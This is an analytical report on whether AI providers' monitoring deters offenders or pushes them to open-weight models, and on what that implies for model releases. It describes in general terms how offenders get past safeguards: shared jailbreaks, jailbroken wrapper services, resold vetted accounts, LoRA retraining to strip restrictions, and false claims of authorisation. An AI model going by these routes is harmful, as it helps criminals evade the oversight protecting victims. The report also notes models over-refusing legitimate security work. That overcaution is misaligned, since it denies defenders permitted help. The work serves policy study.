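Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) conducted a larger study over a longer period, *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*. They collected 97,895 forum discussions from November 2022 to December 2025 and read more than 3,200 of them closely. Forum users had some early success with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. After late 2024 they grew frustrated because new jailbreaks became hard to find and usually stopped working within a week.

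Users then turned to sharing jailbreaks for offline open models, which keep working because a downloaded model does not change. The offline models were slower, needed a lot of computing power and were generally far less useful. This shift is the clearest evidence that a whole community, not just one person, became more interested in private models. Hughes and colleagues link the shift to refusals. They note that police could watch users through chatbots, and that users know this, but do not present it as the reason for the move.

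Hughes and colleagues later extended their collection to 10 July 2026. From January, forum users adopted Claude for coding in large numbers, as legitimate programmers did. Most of the work was ordinary programming for illegal businesses, with little in it to trigger a refusal. Although open-weight models had improved by then, these users chose a company that scans prompts and bans accounts. Evidently, fear of monitoring did not outweigh the appeal of a better coding tool.

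ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* reports a change in the other direction. The security company thinks offenders increasingly prefer uncensored open-weight models because they are more predictable, can run locally for privacy and do not depend on a provider keeping a session open. The last two reasons relate to monitoring and bans, so this is the best evidence that monitoring displaces offenders. But ReliaQuest publishes no counts and does not separate the effect of privacy from that of weaker restrictions.

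Both accounts could be right if offenders use Claude for ordinary code and an uncensored model for requests that Claude would refuse. Cyberoo's *LLM attack workflows* describes a forum discussion about combining models this way. Participants considered reliability and cost as they debated which model to use at each stage of the work.

Talos thinks refusals gave little protection, whereas Hughes and colleagues found "compelling evidence" that they hinder novices. The findings probably differ because Talos mostly saw people who already had a project under way, while the forums also include people who tried, complained and gave up.

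Dupont and colleagues warn that some forum contributors may be undercover security analysts and that skilled offenders may keep their best knowledge to themselves. Neither they nor Hughes and colleagues interviewed offenders, so both teams had to infer motives from what people chose to tell strangers. Hughes and colleagues recommend interviews as a next step.

### The market for private and unrestricted models

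Sellers of criminal AI services have a financial reason to learn what offenders want, and many advertise privacy. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that one such service, Xanthorox, ran on several commercial and third-party AI products, including Gemini, although its seller described it as a "bespoke, privacy preserving self-hosted AI" for producing malware and phishing. Google disabled the accounts and projects behind it.

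The advertisement suggests that the seller expected privacy to attract buyers. The use of Gemini suggests that running an equally good private model was too difficult or expensive. Google found more generally that offenders struggle to develop their own models and rely on mature ones instead.

Xanthorox's customers may have believed they had left monitored services, but some of their prompts still went to Google. Monitoring could not deter them because they did not know about it. Google could cut them all off at once by closing the seller's accounts, though it would have had a harder time identifying individual customers. A survey would have counted these customers as having moved to a private model, so offenders' own statements can overstate displacement.

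Like Xanthorox, many criminal AI products are wrappers, which resell access to a mainstream model together with a jailbreak, according to Help Net Security. At least one well-known service did use an open-weight model. Hughes and colleagues report that people who claimed to have developed it said that it ran on GPT-J 6B, a small model, and that a jailbroken ChatGPT would give the same or better results.

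Some offenders want official accounts instead. OpenAI and Anthropic run programmes that give vetted security teams more freedom to do cyber work, and ReliaQuest found someone selling accounts in such programmes. The asking price rose from $140 to $600. By comparison, a copy of the criminal chatbot WormGPT cost $15 or $50 a month.

ReliaQuest could not verify that the accounts were real, but several forum users wanted to buy one, and one user claimed to have already paid $500. They wanted a hosted model with fewer refusals, even though the provider could still monitor their use. They may have worried less about monitoring because a bought account is in someone else's name. The seller argued that even the smartest model was useless for their purposes if they could not get past its restrictions.

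Buyers do not fully trust private services either. Dupont and colleagues found that forum users suspected criminal AI tools of being police traps or of containing hidden ways to steal their data, and suggest that the police could add to the distrust by flooding forums with bogus products. That might discourage offenders from buying a private service, but it would not affect anyone who already has a model on their own computer.

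Offenders who can't set up such a model can hire someone who can. In one discussion quoted by Dupont and colleagues, a user offered $120 an hour for help finding and setting up AI that would answer illegal questions, and two people replied that they could do it. Sophos' *AI in the underground* reports more offers since January 2026 to hire or work with specialists who can put AI to use for others. In the earlier payoff table, the novice gave up because an open-weight model was too hard to get running. Three hours of help at $120 an hour would cost $360, which may be a small price for a fraudster but too much for someone merely curious.

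### One operation, several models

Theory predicts that organisations with a lot to lose from exposure will move to private models first. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes one that may have done so, although one of its members kept using ChatGPT.

OpenAI banned an account linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user had asked ChatGPT to edit regular reports on what the user called "cyber special operations", covert campaigns against dissidents and foreign critics. According to one report, 300 people in the user's province worked on them. The reports also described extensive use of AI for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing, mainly with open-weight models run locally. OpenAI could not confirm the user's claim in one monthly report that local teams had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese language models,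 and YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images.

In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI found matching hashtags and images online. Hardly anyone had viewed them, and they did not appear to come from OpenAI's models.

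The refusal therefore did not stop the campaign, but the case doesn't show that the unit used a local model for the planning instead. Staff could have written the plan themselves or used another hosted model. The unit also had reasons to run models locally that were unrelated to OpenAI's monitoring. For example, processing large amounts of text is costly, and OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China.

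The user's prompts are more informative. They gave an American company a detailed account of a secret operation, including more than 100 tactics, mostly to improve the prose. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes another influence operation whose members similarly had ChatGPT edit work reports on how they tried to avoid exposure.

These cases point to a weakness in treating such a group as a single decision-maker. Exposure mainly harms the organisation, while an employee with a report due benefits from the better writing tool. An organisation could therefore run its sensitive work on private models and still have staff who describe that work to a hosted one. Even if leaders responded to monitoring as the theory predicts, it would then keep catching their groups through the least careful members.

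### People with the most to fear

Monitoring should most strongly deter people who make sexual images of children. US providers must report such material, so detection is much more likely to lead to prosecution than it is with most other misuse.

The available evidence shows a move to open-weight models. Hughes and colleagues cite research from Anglia Ruskin University, which found that abuse communities retrain models with LoRA, a method that needs little computing power and works on consumer hardware. According to the study, they do this to adapt the models to their purposes and to get around built-in restrictions. Such retraining normally requires access to the model's parameters.

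Neither reason is fear of monitoring, but such fear could still have played a part. A mainstream image service would both refuse such a request and report it. The refusal alone makes the service useless to these offenders, so their choice of a private model is weak evidence of how much they fear being reported.

People's behaviour on permissive hosted services would be more informative. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, cites a report by the news site 404 Media that hacked data from one such service, an "AI girlfriend" site, included prompts describing child sexual abuse. Some of the people who wrote those prompts may not have realised that the company kept them, and others may not have cared.

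Hughes and colleagues write that promoters of Grok, the model built into the social network X, advertised its image generator as having very few restrictions on sexual content. In early 2026, people used it to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. Before that, making such images had required some skill or a paid specialist. In 2023, one forum seller charged $1 for a fake nude picture and $75 for 90.

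Grok's users could have run an image model privately, but many apparently started making such images only when a hosted service made it easy. That suggests refusals and inconvenience had held them back more than fear of being logged. The comparison is imperfect because the feature's advertising may have led users to think nobody would punish them.

There is even less evidence on extremists. Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark measured what models would answer, not which models extremists use. No published study appears to have compared extremist groups' advice about AI and privacy with what their followers then do. Terrorists have strong reasons to avoid monitored services, so the lack of documented cases of avoidance does not show that they keep using such services.

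### Why nobody can estimate a rate

The displacement rate is the number of people who left hosted models because of monitoring, divided by the number who would otherwise have misused them. The records contain neither number. They document one person switching to an uncensored model, growing interest in offline models on criminal forums, and abuse communities using retrained models. The sources connect all three with restrictions. The records also include an unconfirmed claim that a Chinese police operation ran a model locally, with no reason given. No record identifies a person who left a hosted model mainly to avoid being watched.

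One of Talos's ten cases involved a switch. Even if the ten were a random sample, that result would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The rate would also measure switching after refusals rather than switching because of monitoring.

Monitoring could still be displacing a substantial share of offenders to private models. Someone who was wary of AI companies from the beginning might have gone straight to a private model, and their records would show no ban, refusal or switch from a hosted one.

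Researchers could learn more from existing data. Anthropic's retention rule for its strongest models took effect on 9 June 2026, and the forum collection used by Hughes and colleagues continues for a month after that. Researchers could check whether people who had discussed Claude began to talk more about private models, and whether those people mentioned retention or refusals. The strongest models also changed around that time, so the reasons people gave would be better evidence than the number of posts.

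Prices could provide a second measure. In the earlier payoff formula, an offender's expected loss from monitoring is *p* · *s*, the perceived chance of a sanction multiplied by its size. If two services offered the same model with the same restrictions and only one kept logs, a buyer should be willing to pay up to that much more for the one that didn't. A premium of $20 a month would mean that the typical buyer expected to lose little from monitoring, while a premium of $500 would suggest that buyers feared it. The measure works only if buyers believe the seller's promise not to keep logs, and after Xanthorox they have good reason to doubt it.

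## What this implies for release decisions

Developers have to choose how to release a model without knowing how many offenders monitoring deters or sends elsewhere. This uncertainty matters less because a developer that publishes a model's parameters, or weights, can no longer block requests or ban users, and loses any deterrent effect as well. How much that loss matters depends mainly on how far the new model is ahead of models people can already download. Monitoring is a poor reason to withhold the weights if an equally good open-weight model exists. But if the new model is well ahead in a dangerous field, the loss of blocking and bans can justify withholding its weights even if monitoring deters nobody.

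### Five ways to release a model

| Option | Refusals | Incapacitation | Deterrence | Learning from logs | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General hosted access | Yes | Bans close accounts, but people can open new ones | Weak where accounts are disposable | Yes | Yes |
| Hosted access with identity checks | Yes | Stronger, because a ban can follow the person | Stronger for people using their own name | Yes, with names attached | Yes |
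| Access for selected partners | Often relaxed | Almost everyone is shut out from the start | Strong for the partners' staff | Yes, but little about criminals | Yes |
| Delayed release of weights | As hosted until release, then removable | Until release | Until release | Until release | Until release |
| Immediate release of weights | Removable | Only by third-party hosts | Only through hosts and ordinary police work | Only by hosts | No |

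A developer can combine these options for one model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Anthropic released Fable to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos, which has fewer, to a small number of partners doing defensive security work. To limit misuse, it relied on blocking for the public and vetting for the partners. Anthropic will learn little from the partners' logs about how criminals would use Mythos.

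Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that on 14 August Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks and let selected security partners use the model in controlled settings. That is enough time for partners to find and fix some software flaws, but probably too little to learn much about misuse, since some of the operations Anthropic has described ran for a month before it stopped them.

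A developer that is unsure whether to publish a hosted model's weights can keep both options open by waiting, because it can publish them later but can't recall them once they are out. The drawback is that lawful users go without the weights in the meantime.

Some proposals fall between open release and hosted-only access. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered approach to releasing weights, and the Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* suggests that developers might in future give some weights only to verified users. Limiting access to verified users would preserve much of the benefit for researchers, but a single leaked copy would make the weights openly available.

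### What a release adds

The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds, given the models and other tools that people already have. Two invented examples show how this changes the importance of monitoring.

Suppose 100 people want help with the same crime. A developer can either just host its new model or also publish the weights. Each person using the best existing open-weight model does 10 units of harm a month. On the hosted model, the provider prevents 40% of the harm by blocking requests and closing accounts.

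In the first example, the new model is no better than the existing open-weight one. Sixty people use the hosted model and cause 6 units of harm each, 30 use the open-weight model and cause 10 each, and 10 give up, for a total of 660. If the developer publishes the new model's weights, the total stays at 660 because nobody gains a new option. The 60 people on the hosted model could already have switched to an equally good open-weight model and chose not to. Monitoring still prevents a good deal of harm here, but it does so whether or not the developer publishes the weights.

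In the second example, the new model is far ahead and would let each person do 30 units of harm, so more people accept the risk of using it while it is only hosted.

| Group | Harm if only hosted | Harm if the weights are public too | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 who stay on the hosted model | 540 | 540 | 0 |
| 50 who move from the hosted model to a downloaded copy | 900 | 1,500 | 600 |
| 10 who were using the older open-weight model | 100 | 300 | 200 |
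| 5 whom monitoring had deterred | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| 5 who abstain either way | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,540 | 2,490 | 950 |

Publishing now adds 950 units a month, including 600 from the loss of blocking and bans and only 150 from the loss of deterrence. Even without the five deterred people, the release would add 800.

The share of added harm that comes from losing deterrence depends on how well the provider's other controls work. If the provider prevented only 5% of the harm on its own service, losing blocking and bans would add 75 units, and losing deterrence would account for 150 of the 425 units added. A developer with weak filters and slow bans therefore has to rely more on deterrence, the effect with the least evidence, to justify withholding the weights.

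The extra harm also lasts only until someone else publishes an equally good model. If that takes six months and the lead shrinks steadily, withholding the weights avoids about 2,850 units of harm (half of 6 × 950). A two-week delay avoids at most 475. AISI calls the months of lag a preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before the same abilities become available without safeguards, but this time is worth much less if defenders don't use it.

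The choice of baseline can determine a release decision. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written on behalf of Z.ai and the AI safety organisation Concordia AI, sets out a process for these decisions. It recommends the most intensive checks for open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones, and lighter checks for models well below them.

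That comparison treats monitored and unmonitored use as equivalent. An open-weight model could be well behind the best hosted models but far ahead of any other downloadable model. It would then qualify for lighter checks, even though it would greatly increase what an unmonitored offender could do. Tse and colleagues partly correct for this by setting lower danger thresholds for open-weight models and by asking what a well-resourced team could get the model to do after altering its weights. A developer should still compare its model with the best downloadable one.

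Small increases in risk also compound. If each of ten releases is 10% more dangerous than the one before, each may look acceptable, but the tenth is about 2.6 times as dangerous as the model that preceded the first. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend periodic reviews of the cumulative trend.

### The order against Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released the hosted models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government ordered it three days later to suspend access by foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone. *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, called the order the government's most significant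 step so far to restrict access to advanced AI.

The next day, Z.ai began offering GLM-5.2 to subscribers, and it published the weights on 16 June (Lambert, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*). The order can't have caused Z.ai to build the model, because such models take too long to train, but Lambert thinks the company timed the launch to exploit AI researchers' resentment of Anthropic. The US government let a group of American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the order on 30 June. Fable returned on 1 July.

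The order probably prevented little by the marginal-risk test. It followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce exploit code. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but it names the models, so others can check it.

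The result would have been different if the bypass had exposed the full abilities of Mythos, which GLM-5.2 could not match. On ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known browser flaws, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4%, compared with 57.2% for an earlier Mythos model. The gap was small or absent for other work. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 level with leading US models at investigating intrusions and discovering vulnerabilities. Both worked examples can therefore apply to the same model, depending on the crime.

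The order is a poor test of displacement because it removed two models for all users, lawful or not, while other strong hosted models stayed available. An offender therefore had little need to download a model. No published study appears to have traced where Fable's users went during those 19 days.

The terms of the settlement depended on monitoring. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter, seen by Reuters, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, cooperate on protocols for its models and report malicious activity to the government. The department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic did not keep these commitments. Z.ai could not make the same commitments for downloaded copies of GLM-5.2.

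The settlement also made Anthropic's model less usable. Its new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but wrongly flags routine coding more often. Heavier blocking reduces misuse of the hosted model, but it also gives lawful customers a reason to choose a model with fewer restrictions.

### The argument over open weights

Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026) sets out supporters' case for open weights. It compares them with open-source software, which supports most of the internet. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counts 235 companies among the signatories. Google and OpenAI signed even though they sell mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), but Anthropic did not.

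The benefit most relevant to misuse is that defenders can run the models themselves. When the AI platform Hugging Face investigated a break-in, guardrails on leading US models blocked its requests, so it used GLM-5.2 instead, Axios reports. A provider that can't tell an investigator from an intruder will sometimes refuse both. According to SecureWorld's *Alert*, security researcher Niels Provos and Saif Khan, who worked on US export controls, have both argued that restricting American models without a plan for comparable open ones handicaps US defenders and does not slow the spread of dangerous abilities.

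Tse and colleagues list other benefits of publishing a model. A hospital or ministry can keep sensitive data on its own premises. Researchers can examine the model's internal workings, which they generally can't do through an API. Smaller companies can compete, and communities can adapt the model to languages that large developers neglect. Drawing partly on the 2025 proceedings of the Columbia Convening, a meeting on openness and AI safety, they add that publication lets many more people look for flaws.

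These benefits are substantial, and most don't require the most capable model available. The privacy benefit can't be separated from the loss of monitoring, because the same privacy prevents an AI company from seeing either a hospital's records or an extortionist's prompts.

The signatories also argue that relying solely on closed models is not inherently safe, because those models can be breached or misused. That is true, but it is a better argument for securing closed models than for publishing weights, since publishing gives everyone the weights that an attacker would otherwise have to steal.

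Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied in late July that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights, and he called open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good. He argued that banning US businesses from using open-weight models would do nothing about misuse, because bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. He wants mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and says the tests should settle whether open models pose more risk.

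Tests of that kind would supply much of what a release decision needs, especially if the testers also tried removing the model's safeguards. But a test of abilities alone will give two models with identical abilities the same score, even if a company monitors only one of them. Testers would also have to estimate how much misuse the provider blocks or interrupts, and how good the downloadable alternatives are.

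Amodei disagrees most clearly with the letter over whether broad access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei fears that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a vaccine takes years. If so, a few months' lead gives defenders too little time, and the case for keeping such abilities out of open-weight models is much stronger than it is for the ability to exploit software flaws that companies can patch in weeks. Amodei's company sells closed models and would benefit from rules that burdened open ones, but signatories such as Nvidia, which sells the chips that open models run on, have commercial interests too.

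Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reaches a more sweeping conclusion, that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". Uren's main example is a hacker in Addis Ababa who used two hosted models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, the models flagged only ten policy violations. The hacker claimed to have authorisation and carried on. Uren thinks that a locally run model would now do the job as well, and wants governments to focus on strengthening their defences.

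For routine hacking, Uren is probably right, and the first worked example applies. Uren's argument is weaker for the most capable models, because stronger defences take time to build and withholding weights gives defenders some of that time. The providers' controls achieved little against the hacker, who was careless enough to edit a résumé on the computer used for the attacks. Better monitoring might have stopped the hacker, who was still choosing hosted models.

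Some open-weight developers accept much of the case for caution. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* calls safe open models public goods, but acknowledges that misuse risks are real and release is irreversible. The company favours staged releases and support for defenders, and is researching whether developers can separate dangerous abilities from general ones. Tse and colleagues report that filtering hazardous material out of training data is among the most durable protections, because a user can't reactivate knowledge the model never acquired. But the user can still supply that knowledge from elsewhere.

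### What developers can see after release

Developers can still observe some uses of a model after publishing its weights, and Tse and colleagues describe several indirect methods. Developers can look for misuse of similar hosted models, which may suggest what people are doing with downloaded ones. They can examine altered versions that people upload to public sites. They can also embed watermarks in a model's output, or fingerprints that help identify models derived from it, though determined users can remove or defeat both.

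These methods mostly preserve the ability to learn about misuse. A watermark may show which model wrote a scam email, but it doesn't show who used the model, so it does little to raise that person's chance of being punished. Altered copies are also hard to govern, because one skilled team can remove a model's refusals and upload the result for novices, and the original restrictions on use don't reliably carry over.

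Tse and colleagues therefore see the sites that distribute models and the companies that run them as the main places left to check and monitor customers. Checks and monitoring there would reach many users of the largest models, because few people can run those models on their own hardware.

### Measures that would raise the risk of being caught

Identity checks address the weakest step in monitoring, which is connecting an account to a person. In the earlier six-step example, if investigators identified 90% of banned users instead of half, the expected loss from one attempt would rise from 12 units to about 21. That could deter many people who use their own names. The professional in the earlier payoff table would tolerate a 60% risk before leaving the hosted model, so for professionals the checks would probably increase penalties more than they reduced offending.

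Identity checks would also raise the price of other people's identities. Criminals already use stolen API keys, and forum users have offered hundreds of dollars for accounts that had passed a provider's vetting. The June order has given companies another reason to consider checks. In its guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises developers and their customers to assess whether they need controls on users' nationality.

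Identity checks would greatly reduce privacy. De Mello Barreto points out that conversations with AI can expose intimate thoughts directly, which bank records seldom do. A leak that linked these conversations to legal names would do far more damage than a leak of anonymous ones. The checks would probably also discourage more people from asking lawful questions, and people without suitable documents would lose access. Limiting the checks to the most dangerous capabilities would avoid much of this harm and focus the deterrent where open-weight alternatives are weakest.

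Providers could also share bans, so that someone banned by one company can't simply join another. This would help against the operators who have moved between ChatGPT and Claude. It would also make mistakes more harmful, since a person wrongly banned by one company could lose access to every major service at once. A sharing scheme would need a common standard of evidence and a single appeals process. Sharing descriptions of methods would put far less personal information at risk than sharing names, but would do less to stop a particular person.

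When providers share bans, a banned user loses access to the other monitored services, and open-weight models become the obvious alternative. Some people would give up at that point, and others would switch to open-weight models, where no provider would see what they do. With the figures in the first worked example above, each person who switched would add 4 units of harm, while each who gave up would remove 6. Sharing bans is therefore likely to reduce harm from casual offenders, but it could increase harm from determined groups that another provider was already disrupting.

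Governments could require third-party hosts of open-weight models to verify customers, keep logs or scan for serious misuse. The misuse this displaces may be less harmful than the misuse displaced by the other measures, because someone who leaves a host for their own computer usually has to accept a smaller model, perhaps a year behind the best hosted ones, unless they can afford much better hardware. But they could instead move to a host in a country without such rules. The rules would also weaken one of the main reasons for using open weights, since many businesses choose their own host to keep their data away from an AI developer. A company that only rents out computers can't scan prompts without intruding on everything else its customers do, so requiring it to verify who is paying is more realistic.

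A legal duty to report misuse would raise the chance that detection leads to a penalty. The closest US precedent is the law on child sexual abuse material, which requires companies to report what they find but not to look for it. De Mello Barreto explains that appeals courts have upheld the law because it does not require searches, and one court wrote that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching". The US Constitution restricts searches by the government, and a company that searches because the law compels it may count as the government's agent.

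Lawmakers could instead require providers to keep records, as US banks have had to since 1970. The Supreme Court upheld the banking rules in 1974, partly because the government still needed legal process to see the records. But in 2018 it gave stronger protection to mobile phone location data, and de Mello Barreto thinks courts might treat conversations with AI similarly. The suggested safeguards include scanning only for signs of catastrophic misuse, deleting records after a fixed period and barring the police from using them for other purposes.

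A reporting duty would also need a high standard of evidence. With the 5% false-alarm rate in the earlier example, only one flag in 539 was correct. If the law required a report for every flag, the police would receive mostly the private conversations of innocent people and would have little chance of finding the few real cases. Requiring reports only after human review would avoid this, but the reports would arrive later.

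Such a duty can also change what providers do. De Mello Barreto warns that companies that must report only what they discover may choose to monitor less. They could also move their models onto customers' devices, or use encryption that lets a server process a prompt without reading it. Offenders would then have an unmonitored service without changing providers, and the police could receive fewer reports than they do now.
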